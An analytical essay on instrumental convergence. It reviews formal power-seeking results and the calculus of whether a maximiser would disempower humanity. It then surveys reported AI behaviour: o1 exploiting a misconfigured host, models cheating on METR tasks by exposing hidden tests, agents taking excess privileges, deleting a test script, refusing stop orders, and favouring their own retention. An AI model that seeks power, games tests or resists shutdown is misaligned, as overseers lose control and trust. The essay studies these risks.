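Arbital gives the example of landing on a distant planet and finding giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. We could guess that somebody built them for a purpose without knowing what it was, because many different projects need an efficient way to move energy. It would be riskier to predict that every advanced civilisation uses superconductors, since there may be a better way that we haven't discovered.

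"Gather more resources" is broader still. To refute it for the paperclip maximiser, we would need a plan that gathers nothing more and yet makes more paperclips than any plan that does. Arbital's sufficient condition for an agent to use all the energy it can get explains why such a plan is hard to find. For every plan π, there has to be another plan π′ that uses one more joule and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi'] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$$

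If an agent could improve any plan by using more energy, its best plan must use all the energy available, because otherwise a slightly better plan would use what was left. We can check whether the condition holds without knowing what the best plan looks like. Whatever a paperclip maximiser is doing, it could presumably use some extra energy to make a few more paperclips as well.

There is no similar argument for human labour. Adding a human doesn't improve every plan that lacks one, because the human needs food and space that could go to another machine. This difference is the main reason the claim about resources survives an objection that defeats most claims about kindness.

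The condition can fail too. If fetching a joule from a distant star uses up two joules, the agent is better off leaving it there. The condition can also fail when an agent has a limited task and a penalty for using resources. Suppose an AI has to make 32 paperclips and starts with a 0.1% chance of having miscounted. Each check halves that chance and uses one unit of energy. If the AI cares only about the chance of success, another check is always worthwhile. If its objective also subtracts a millionth for every unit of energy, it does best to stop after nine checks, because a tenth would raise the chance of success by slightly less than a millionth. According to Arbital, few objectives are likely to have both a limited task and such a penalty unless designers deliberately build them in.

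The broad claim also predicts less than it may seem to, because buying a box of nails and stripping the Earth both count as gathering resources. Taking everything that people own is a much narrower strategy, and the argument about one more joule doesn't show that it is the best way to get that joule.

### Turner's rooms and what "most" means

Arbital considers one objective at a time, while other researchers have tried to prove results about most objectives at once. In an early attempt, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a world of separate regions, in which an agent divides its resources among the regions and fixed rules determine how many new resources it gets. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) points out that a result that relies on such specific rules gives only limited support to a thesis about a wide range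 of situations.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves results for a much larger class of environments, modeled as Markov decision processes. In this standard model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each one, given by a *reward function*. The agent's objective is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

In the main example, the agent first chooses to enter a left room, enter a right room, or shut down, and it can't undo this choice. If it shuts down, it stays in one state forever. The right room has two states, and the agent can stay in either. The left room also has two, but the agent can stay in only one of them and can visit the other at most every second step.

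Suppose each of these five states has a random reward between 0 and 1, independent of the others, and the agent cares about its long-run average reward.

| First move | Best long-run reward, on average | Chance that this move is best |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.50 | 24% |
| Go left | 0.58 | 29% |
| Go right | 0.67 | 47% |

The middle column is what Turner and colleagues call the agent's *power* after each move. It measures how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. Their general definition of the power of a state s is

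$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

V* is the largest total reward the agent can get from s onwards. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there. The discount rate, γ, is how much each step counts compared with the step before, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. If γ is zero, the agent cares only about its next state, so having more options later gives it no reason to go right.

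Their theorem applies to any set of rewards, random or not, and covers every way of rearranging them among the states. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, for example, Thorstad (2026) gives the shutdown state a reward of 3, both left-hand states 2, and both right-hand states 1. An agent with these rewards shuts down. But there are 30 ways to assign these five rewards to the five states. Shutting down is best in 6 of them, going left in 9, and going right in 12, with ties in the other 3.

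Turner and colleagues consider two moves that lead to separate regions, where one region contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the other. They prove that at least as many rearrangements of a reward function favour the move to the larger region as favour the other move. This is what they mean by "most" reward functions favouring keeping options open. Because the result compares only these two moves, it can hold even if the move to the larger region is best less than half the time, as it is here.

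The theorem also applies only to agents that act optimally. Turner acknowledges in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the argument to trained agents that meet a new situation. They start with any rewards that make shutdown the best choice, then swap the shutdown reward with that of a state the agent could keep returning to, which makes shutdown no longer the best choice. Each set of rewards that favours shutdown therefore has counterparts that favour avoiding it. The result depends on several simplifying assumptions about training.

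### Tarsney's four kinds of power

Tarsney makes fewer assumptions about the environment. His agent makes a finite series of choices, with some chance events along the way, and ends at one of a finite number of outcomes. It maximises expected utility, but we know almost nothing about what it wants. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is possible unless it rates every outcome the same, and swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an assignment that is just as likely.

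He measures power by the *lotteries* that an agent can bring about. A lottery gives a probability for each outcome, such as a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of sunshine. He defines three grades of convergence for a choice between two options. Power is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option as the other, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the more powerful option, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. The grade he can prove depends on which of four definitions of power he uses.

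| Option A gives more power than B if | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| A offers all of B's lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
| A extends B's lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| A offers a copy of all of B's lotteries, with the outcomes relabelled, and at least one more | Weak |
| A extends such a copy in every direction | Strict |

Survival usually counts as power on the first definition. A dead agent can't affect anything, and an agent that survives could get much the same result by doing nothing, so survival adds lotteries without removing any. Free information is similar, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Money may satisfy the second definition if it makes an agent better at achieving anything it might want.

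Gallow objects that some definitions make it trivial that power is valuable. An ability with no drawbacks is always useful, but the same is true of birthday candles with no drawbacks, or the ability to dance the Macarena. Tarsney answers that his results aren't quite that trivial, because an agent that gains from extra power may accept some loss or risk to get it. He agrees, though, that the first two definitions are very demanding, because real choices almost always close off some possibilities while opening others.

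The third definition allows for such trade-offs, but it gives only weak convergence. In Tarsney's example, going up gives the agent a 1/2 chance of outcome A, 1/3 of B and 1/6 of C. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries over A, B and C, with chances of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down gives more power, since it offers the upward lottery with A and B swapped, plus another. But an agent that prefers A to B goes up and one that prefers B to A goes down, so the odds are even. The extra lottery doesn't change them because it appeals only to agents that would go down anyway.

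Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will prefer. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each.

| What the agent wants | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it raises one |
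|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome | 100% | 92% |
| To reach one good outcome | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please values the power to prevent disasters, while one that is hard to please values the power to bring about something rare. We can't say which kind of power an agent is more likely to choose unless we know something about its goals.

### What a third option changes

Tarsney defines convergence for choices between two options, but real agents usually have more. Suppose the more powerful option lets an agent pick either of two outcomes, while a rival leads to a single different outcome. On Tarsney's assumptions, all three outcomes are equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so it takes the more powerful option two times in three. With three such rivals, each leading to a different outcome, there are five outcomes, and the agent takes the more powerful option only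 two times in five. The agent would still choose that option over any single rival two times in three, but when all four options are available, it will probably choose one of the rivals.

If the powerful option gives access to k outcomes and there are n rivals with one outcome each, the chance that the agent chooses power is

$$\frac{k}{k+n}$$

The raffle formula applies here too, with k tickets for the powerful option. With ten outcomes, that option beats any single rival 91% of the time but beats twenty rivals together only 33% of the time. A bid for power is therefore hard to predict for the same reason kindness was. Absolute convergence still holds, because an option certain to be better than each rival is certain to be better than all of them.

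Gallow finds that a third option can also create a bias where there was none. He considers an AI called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. She may care about anything, including which action she takes, and knowing how much she values one possible world doesn't help us predict how much she values another. For any two actions in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. But when she has three actions to choose from, her chances of choosing each can differ. In an example from an earlier draft of Gallow's paper, they are 38%, 33% and 29%.

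This happens because some actions leave more to chance than others. If an action leads to a coin toss between two worlds, its value to Sia is the average of the two, and averages vary less than single values. An action whose result is certain is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. Gallow proves that this bias has limits. When Sia has three actions to choose from, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, and when there are four, each has at least a 12.5% chance.

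### Biases, but not always towards power

Gallow finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of choices. She tends to prefer actions that allow her more choices later. Suppose she can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others tomorrow. If each of the ten is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 90% chance that she waits. She also tends to keep her present desires, because a later self with different desires may choose something she doesn't want now.

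A preference for more choices can lead an agent to risk death. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if she survives she faces the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with roulette, so if she picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

The bias towards keeping her desires is the only one that matches an item on Bostrom's list of convergent means, and other philosophers dispute it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* instead argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that neither accounts based on raising probability nor those based on fit between an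 action and a goal lead to dangerous convergence.

Gallow shows that any one complete plan is as likely to be better than another as worse. A commenter on his draft raised the important objection that a claim of convergence is about a class of plans, such as all those that begin by improving the agent's technology. Nearly every agent's best plan could belong to that class even if no single plan in it had an advantage over any single plan outside it.

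For example, suppose an agent has ten steps to set a dial. It can turn the dial by up to 1 unit in each step, or it can spend the first step building a tool that lets it turn the dial by up to 10 units in each of the remaining nine. If its target is equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to 100, the tool gets the dial closer to the target 90% of the time and makes no difference otherwise. Agents with different targets will follow different plans, but most of the plans begin with building the tool.

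Gallow replied that there are two competing biases, and that he doesn't know which is stronger. There may be more plans that begin with gaining power, but such plans may also leave more to chance. The commenter suggested removing both biases by making the consequences certain and keeping the number of possible actions the same, as in the dial example.

The remaining disagreement is about goals. The agent with the dial cares only about where the dial ends up, and nearby settings are almost as good as the target. Gallow's Sia might care just as much about whether she builds the tool, so reaching 50 with the tool may be worth far less to her than reaching 50 without it. If we know nothing about an agent's desires, Gallow's assumption is reasonable. But a paperclip maximiser cares only about the total number of paperclips, so it is much more like the agent with the dial.

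### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that even a sound proof of convergence would leave most of the work undone. He separates three claims that writers on AI risk often run together:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

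Someone can find money useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad has many uses for money and hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Very few people try to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most of us find the prospect unappealing.

A single-objective optimiser has no other values to hold it back, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. The third claim still needs a separate argument for such an agent, as the AI fetching milk shows. Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues don't provide one. They conjecture that far-sighted agents will gather resources at the expense of other agents, but their proofs are about keeping options open. An agent that puts itself in a better position to save the whales also gains power in their sense.

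He also questions what we can learn by counting reward functions. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Dreamland contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by Turner's theorem, most reward functions favour going there. If Dreamland has 20 states with independent random rewards, the chance that the agent leaves the rest of the world alone rises from 24% to 87%.

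Thorstad says this leaves two possibilities. If agents really would enter Dreamland, we have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would notice that all the ways of counting sheep are much alike and value them similarly, then we can infer little from the number of states about what an agent will choose, and the same is true for ordinary shutdown.

The second possibility is more plausible. If the 20 states all have the same reward, they should count as one, like the plans that differed only in the colour of the factory, and the chance of choosing Dreamland falls back to 24%. The theorems are informative only if the states we count differ in ways the agent cares about.

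But if we know the objective, we don't have to count reward functions. Counting sheep makes no paperclips, so a paperclip maximiser won't enter Dreamland, however large it is. The Dreamland example weakens the inference from what most reward functions favour to what an agent with unknown goals will do. It doesn't affect the argument about one more joule, which we can check separately for paperclips, diamonds or any other objective.

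Thorstad's last objection is that rearranged goals may not be goals an agent could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but his actual values aren't just luck. He could commit many other crimes against her, and adding them to his list of options doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, training may reliably give an AI goals that make it willing to shut down.

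Tarsney agrees that he hasn't shown that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. He and Thorstad differ more about how much evidence it takes to justify concern. A proof that agents are only slightly more likely than not to seek power would be poor grounds for predicting that a particular agent will. But Tarsney observes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to justify concern. To apply that figure to a real AI, we would need evidence about how its training shapes its goals.

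### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney's main defence of the thesis concerns agents that might gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. This avoids the problem of comparing different kinds of power, because an agent with absolute power could get anything it might want. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position. Absolute power is unlikely in practice, but Tarsney shows that power close to it is almost as attractive.

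The agent still has to consider what it could have without trying. Let 1 be the value of its best outcome and 0 the value of its worst. Suppose an attempt to gain near-absolute power succeeds with probability p and otherwise leads to the worst outcome. If the agent can expect v from a quiet life, it makes the attempt only if

$$p > v$$

An agent that wants a button to stay pressed, and has a 99% chance of that if it cooperates, won't attempt a takeover that has a 95% chance of success. A paperclip maximiser that could make 10²⁰ paperclips by cooperating, or 10⁵⁵ by taking over, has a v of only 10⁻³⁵, so it would attempt a takeover at almost any odds. Both agents satisfy Arbital's condition for using more energy, but the button-presser has far less to gain from taking over.

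Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence if no AI can hope for anything close to absolute power, perhaps because many people and AIs keep each other in check. Seeking power in such a world is risky and may mean giving up other things the agent wants.

### Is disempowering people the best plan?

An agent could gain power without taking it from anybody. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings anyone else proposed, so each has absolute power over the pizza. One person's power reduces another's only when they want different things and won't give way. People and a paperclip maximiser would want different things, so they would probably conflict over some resources. In his thesis, Turner speculates that most optimal policies would conflict with human interests for this reason, but he acknowledges that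 we don't yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek power tend to disempower others.

Gallow doubts that the biases he describes would lead Sia to eliminate humanity. A plan to do so might leave a great deal to chance, because it would depend on how people fought back. It might also leave her with fewer choices, since other agents keep presenting her with new decisions. These doubts apply to an agent whose desires are unknown. We know what a paperclip maximiser wants, so we can compare the plans directly.

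The paperclip maximiser gets only 10²⁰ paperclips if it cooperates on our terms, but it could also leave Earth. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, so if a paperclip weighs a gram, the whole planet would make less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth of the 10⁵⁵ paperclips within reach. An AI that could travel to other stars could let people keep the Earth and still make almost as many paperclips.

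Suppose it loses everything with probability q if it tries to disempower people, and with probability r if it leaves them in control of the Earth. Let h be the share of all the resources within its reach that it would give up by leaving them alone. It then does better by disempowering them if

$$q < r + h(1-r)$$

| Situation | q | r | h | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI can reach the stars and people pose little threat to it there | 1% | 0.1% | 10⁻²⁷ | Leave |
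| The AI can reach the stars but people are likely to interfere | 0.1% | 1% | 10⁻²⁷ | Disempower |
| The AI can't leave, and people hold half the resources | 1% | 0.1% | 50% | Disempower |

When the AI can leave, h is so small that the atoms in our bodies hardly matter, and the decision depends on whether it is riskier to fight people or to leave them alone. The people it left behind might build a second AI that could compete with it for the stars, so r would not fall to zero even if people themselves could do it no harm. As the first AI became more powerful, q would fall too, so the better plan could change over time from leaving to disempowering people.

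The AI may also want the Earth for launching probes soon, rather than for its mass. Arbital notes that distant stars are gradually passing beyond reach. If dismantling the Earth would let the AI launch more probes sooner, it could lose far more by sparing the planet than the 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips that the Earth's mass would make. But the Moon, Mercury or a small part of the Earth might be enough to launch the probes.

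Ignoring people while staying on the Earth is a weaker alternative, because the AI and people would need the same land and energy. Bargaining could reduce both q and r, but the AI would have to give something up. An AI could also disempower people without killing them. For example, an AI that feared only a rival could destroy the most advanced computers and the factories that make them, then leave. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on what people could still do afterwards, and Thorstad notes that several kinds of disempowerment might fall well short of one.

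For a single-objective optimiser, then, the case for expecting harm depends on four premises:

- **Its objective keeps rising as it gets more resources.** This is true of a paperclip maximiser, but not of an AI with a limited task and a penalty for using more than it needs.
- **It has a realistic chance of near-absolute power.** Otherwise the risks of trying may outweigh the gains, especially for an agent that already expects to get most of what it wants.
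- **It can't get nearly as much elsewhere.** This is most likely to be true of an AI that still depends on the Earth's factories and power stations, or that would lose valuable time by going around us.
- **Or, if it can, people are more dangerous to it when it leaves them alone than when it fights them.** This depends on how well people can defend themselves and on whether they will build a rival.

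The case needs the first two premises and either the third or the fourth. None of the theorems establishes the third or the fourth, because those premises are about technology, geography and what people are likely to do, rather than objectives in general. A paperclip maximiser that could leave the Earth would have a reason to let people keep it only if they were hard to defeat there and posed little threat to its plans elsewhere.

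## Check whether the real agent has a single objective

The arguments so far concern an agent that ranks every policy by one quantity and always prefers more of it. Someone could accept all of them and still reasonably doubt that anyone will build such an agent. But an AI can differ from a single-objective optimiser in several ways, and some of them protect people much better than others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI runs a paperclip workshop for a month and has three plans to choose from.

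| Plan | Paperclips | Neighbours who lose their homes | Hours of work for the AI | Legal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the workshop as it is | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Rent more machines | 1,200 | 0 | 30 | Yes |
| Seize ten neighbours' homes | 1,500 | 10 | 200 | No |

A single-objective optimiser seizes the homes, because 1,500 is more than 1,200.

### Other values, modest goals, limited effort and firm rules

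Now suppose the AI also cares about its neighbours, and counts each one who keeps a home as worth w paperclips. Seizing the homes yields 300 more paperclips than renting machines but costs ten people their homes, so the AI leaves them alone if

$$10w > 300 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w > 30$$

A second value helps only if it outweighs the gain, and the gain can grow. If a new process let the AI make 15,000 paperclips out of the ten houses, w would have to be more than 1,380. An AI with a w of 100 would treat its neighbours well until somebody invented that process.

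Thorstad describes two ways an agent with several values could be dangerous. In *catastrophic underweighting*, it gives far too little weight to some kinds of human disempowerment. In *rapid swamping*, it values another goal so highly that an achievable amount of that goal outweighs the harm. A w of 5 would be underweighting, and the new process swamps a w of 100. Thorstad thinks some misalignment is likely, since even an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. But he objects that arguments for catastrophe need one of the two extreme kinds of misalignment and seldom show that it will occur.

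An AI with a modest goal might want only 1,000 paperclips. All three plans would then satisfy it completely. The goal would give it no reason to seize the homes or to leave them alone, so even a faint concern for the neighbours would be enough to make it leave them alone. But this holds only if all three plans are exactly as likely to succeed. If seizing the homes made success even slightly more likely, an AI that maximised its chance of success would seize them, just as the button-pressing agent would use up another star.

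A *satisficer* avoids this by accepting any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 95% chance of success. This removes the pressure towards the harmful plan but does not rule it out, because seizing the homes is also good enough.

A limit on effort can rule out seizing homes. If the AI will work for at most 40 hours a month, it can't spend 200 hours seizing them, so it rents machines instead. But if it can spend 20 hours writing a second program that has no such limit, that program can seize the homes. The limit therefore has to cover the work that the AI sets in motion as well as its own.

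A rule against breaking the law excludes the third plan, and the prospect of 15,000 paperclips can't change that. The AI then picks the best remaining plan. In this respect a rule protects people better than a weight does. But the AI still searches the permitted plans just as hard. If it could legally buy the only road to the houses, close it, and buy the houses cheaply when the owners gave up, it would. The rule must also tolerate some risk, since almost every action has some chance of breaking a law somewhere.

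### Would an easygoing AI stay easygoing?

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, doubts that modest AIs would protect us for long. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that cure cancer, and he doesn't expect an AI that gives up easily to cure it.

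Yudkowsky's example of an AI that didn't give up is o1, a 2024 model from OpenAI. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a secret string of text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the host machine, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the string. OpenAI had trained o1 to notice errors, back up and try again, and Yudkowsky thinks these habits helped it get past the failed start. He compares it to the chess program Stockfish, which tries to keep every pawn. Someone could build a version that gives pawns away once a win is certain, but it would not be simpler to build.

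The o1 case is good evidence that training for hard problems produces persistence. It is weaker evidence about scale, because o1 stopped once it had the string. Developers also train models to respect limits. Yudkowsky grants that this training might work on problems like those in the training set, at least until the AI becomes clever enough to reflect on what its developers did to it.

He also argues that moderation is unstable. An AI content with "good enough" might build a successor that isn't, just as a lazy person who could build tireless genies might find that easier than working. If training gives an AI a hundred goals, he expects that more energy would always serve at least one of them better, which is enough to make the AI seek all of it.

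If each of 100 goals independently has a chance p of being insatiable, the chance that at least one of them is insatiable is

$$1-(1-p)^{100}$$

which is 99.4% for a p of 5%. But the same formula applies to concern for people. If each goal has even a 1% chance of including some concern for whether humans live, the chance that at least one does is 63%. A messy set of goals is therefore likely to contain something that wants the whole Sun, and may well contain something that would give up a little of it for us.

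### What the Earth's sunlight costs

Yudkowsky's figure for the price of sparing us comes from geometry. If an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors at the Earth's distance, d, it has to leave a hole the size of the Earth's disc, which has radius R. The hole's share of the whole sphere is

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{6.4\times10^{6}}{2\times1.5\times10^{11}}\right)^2 \approx 4.5\times10^{-10}$$

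or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. People often take a number like this as reassuring. Yudkowsky replies that Bernard Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, and that the "if he wanted to" matters much more than his $170 billion. Suppose an AI values our survival at a fraction w of what it could get from the Sun's entire output. It leaves the hole if w is more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A w of one billionth is enough, but if w is zero, no price is low enough.

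The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that w may well be above zero. People care a little about other creatures, including many they have no use for, and he finds it plausible that AIs will be at least slightly nice to us in the same way. He estimates that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its total resources, so very slight concern for us would be enough for it to spare us. Yudkowsky thinks human niceness is an accident of our evolution that AIs won't share by default, at least in any form we would like.

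Random generosity wouldn't save us. As Yudkowsky points out, if Arnault spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and there are many more things he could buy. So we need a reason to expect concern for humans in particular. One possible reason is that developers train today's models on human writing and then train them further to be considerate to the people they talk to. This makes concern for humans much less arbitrary than a random purchase, though it doesn't show that the concern would survive in a far more capable AI.

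An AI could also care about humans in a way that conflicts with what they want. People on both sides of the dispute accept that a trillionth of such an AI's resources, spent as we would want, could give everyone alive a good future. But an agent searches for a third option for each of its values, so an AI that cared slightly about there being living humans would look for the way to have some that used the fewest resources. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts. Eight billion of them need 800 gigawatts, which is about five millionths of the sunlight reaching the Earth. An AI could supply that power without letting sunlight through to the Earth, and the people it kept might have nothing beyond what their bodies need to stay alive.

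Sunlight may not be the main thing the AI would lose by sparing people, either. In the earlier case where people were likely to interfere with its plans, the AI ran a 1% risk of losing everything if it left them in control and a 0.1% risk if it fought them. It would leave them in control only if it cared about them enough to give up about 0.9% of everything within its reach, which is 20 million times as much as the sunlight. An AI that cared only slightly about people could still disempower them without killing them, if that was almost as safe for it as killing them.

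This is one reason someone can expect a little kindness from AI and still fear a takeover. Christiano gives about even odds that an AI takeover would kill billions. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which its author calls very speculative, predicts that a large fraction of people would die but that extinction is unlikely. The notes add that moderate disagreements about the death toll shouldn't much change what anyone does now.

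### Niceness is different from liking the right things

An AI that maximised something better than paperclips could still be dangerous. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a utilitarian with enough power who wants only as much pleasure as possible. Human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so the utilitarian's best plan would be to use our atoms for whatever produces it most efficiently.

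Carlsmith thinks decent people, unlike either maximiser, are nice, by which he means that they give other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. If you woke up among aliens who didn't want to die, their wish not to die would be a reason not to kill them, whatever you thought of their way of life. He doesn't think we should satisfy everyone's preferences, since some agents are sadists.

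He also stresses boundaries, such as property, bodily autonomy and the borders between countries. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who love paperclips and spend their own money filling their garages with boxes of them. By ordinary liberal standards they are no more of a problem than stamp collectors. Their paperclips are worth no more than the maximiser's, but they don't take other people's property to get them.

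In the workshop example, niceness works like the weight w and boundaries work like the rule. Carlsmith's paperclip lovers seem to have both, so each covers some of the gaps the other leaves. A rule against theft wouldn't stop them buying the road and closing it, but concern for the neighbours would. Carlsmith admits that the boundaries are hard to draw, and asks, for example, whether the state may tax rich paperclip lovers to help poor people who love staples.

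Carlsmith's essay separates what an agent likes from how it treats others while pursuing it. An AI could have strange tastes and still treat others well, so strange tastes alone are not evidence of danger. Carlsmith says he isn't predicting that misaligned AIs will resemble the sect, or that AIs will be nice.

### The score and the task

A current AI system may not have a single objective, even if its developers used a single number as the reward in training, as they often do. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. It learned to value keys as well as open chests, though the researchers hadn't rewarded it for keys alone, and when keys were plentiful it went on collecting them and ignored the chests. Another system did pursue its reward, which depended on the height of the top of a red Lego brick. Its designers had intended it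 to stack the brick on a blue one, but it stood the brick on end instead.

Language models now show behaviour like the second system's in far more complicated tasks. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

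| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The gap between them shows how much the result depends on the choice of U. The same cheating counts as competent work if U is passing the test, but as failure if U is doing the task as its designers meant it.

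Frequent cheating suggests that passing the test strongly influenced what the model did, but it doesn't show that nothing else did. METR also thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, and a fixed objective wouldn't obviously change with the wording. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

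METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since that suggests OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR also warned that a later model with a much cleaner record could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour, like bad behaviour, could come from more than one objective.

### Looking for power-seeking

Gathering power is different from cheating on a test, and Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested for it directly in *SysAdmin*. They had seven models administer a Linux computer, with ten tasks in a row, and checked whether the models took more access or resources than each task needed. For example, a model asked to create a user account with read-only access doesn't need to give itself permanent control of the machine.

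An AI judge flagged 51 cases of power-seeking across 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers explicitly told a model to acquire privileges and resist termination, the judge flagged every run, so it can recognise blatant cases.

The low rates are probably close to right, but the correction could only lower them. The reviewers checked a sample of the 2,749 cases that the judge had called harmless, agreed with the judge on the whole sample, and assumed they would agree on the rest. If the judge was wrong about 1% of the 2,749, there were about 27 more cases. On the other hand, Azarm and colleagues think some of Gemini's flagged behaviour was confusion. It could see the names of later tasks, so it guessed what they involved and started on them.

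Models also resisted an order to stop. While a model was working, the researchers sent it a security alert, with the correct code, telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. These refusals resemble the self-preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but they could also come from doubt that the alert was genuine. Claude's stated reason was that the alert came in a user's message and that an attacker could have copied the code from its instructions. GPT-5.2 asked for signed credentials. A careful employee with no wish to keep working might do the same. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to send the order through a channel that the model trusts and see whether the refusals stop.

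When Azarm and colleagues warned that they would terminate any model that passed fewer than 70% of its tests, Opus 4.6 often went back to fix earlier failures and openly said it was doing so to get above the threshold. It may have been acting to survive, or it may have taken the threshold as a statement of what its users wanted. Across all the models, adding the threat alone didn't raise the rate of flagged power-seeking, which was 1% with the threat and 2% without it.

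Of the agents in the study, Grok 4 Fast came closest to having limited effort. It tried a hard task for four or five turns and then moved on. It never opened the test files and showed no significant cheating, but it completed at most 43% of its tasks. GPT-5.2 completed up to 75% and sometimes cheated, once by deleting a test script after struggling for 15 turns. This fits Yudkowsky's view that customers will prefer the AI that doesn't give up, although Opus 4.6 completed more tasks, 75–81%, and cheated much less than GPT-5.2.

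*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models favour themselves when judging if a better system should replace an existing one. Models playing the existing system tended to favour themselves when the new system was only slightly better, but when playing the new system, most favoured replacement for any improvement. The drawbacks of switching could justify keeping a slightly worse system, but they can't explain why a model's judgment depends on which system it is playing.

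The bias shrank as the newcomer's advantage grew. The models therefore didn't behave like an agent that cared only about surviving, which would never concede, or like one that cared only about performance, which would concede as soon as the newcomer was better. Their behaviour resembles that of the AI that weighed paperclips against its neighbours' homes, but it could also come from a bias in judging close cases, even if the models place no value on survival. And the test measures what models recommend, which may differ from what they would do to stay in service.

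### Do models take a shortcut because it is useful?

In 2025, He and colleagues built a test called InstrumentalEval to find out whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) classes it as partly a test of what models can do and partly a test of what they tend to do. The paper also warns that tests of this kind often use special pressure or cover a single family of behaviour. A model's response to a dramatic story about its own shutdown may depend more on the story than on the model's goals. In an earlier experiment, models often sabotaged a shutdown while solving maths problems, but a later analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions.

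Their own test uses routine office problems. In one, a cloud service is about to run short of money. The model can scale the service down and request an extension, or it can take a shortcut and move credits from another team's budget without the finance department's approval. The test has seven such tasks, each in eight versions. Ten models each attempted every version three times, and they took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 attempts (5.1%).

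| Version of the task | Attempts that took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
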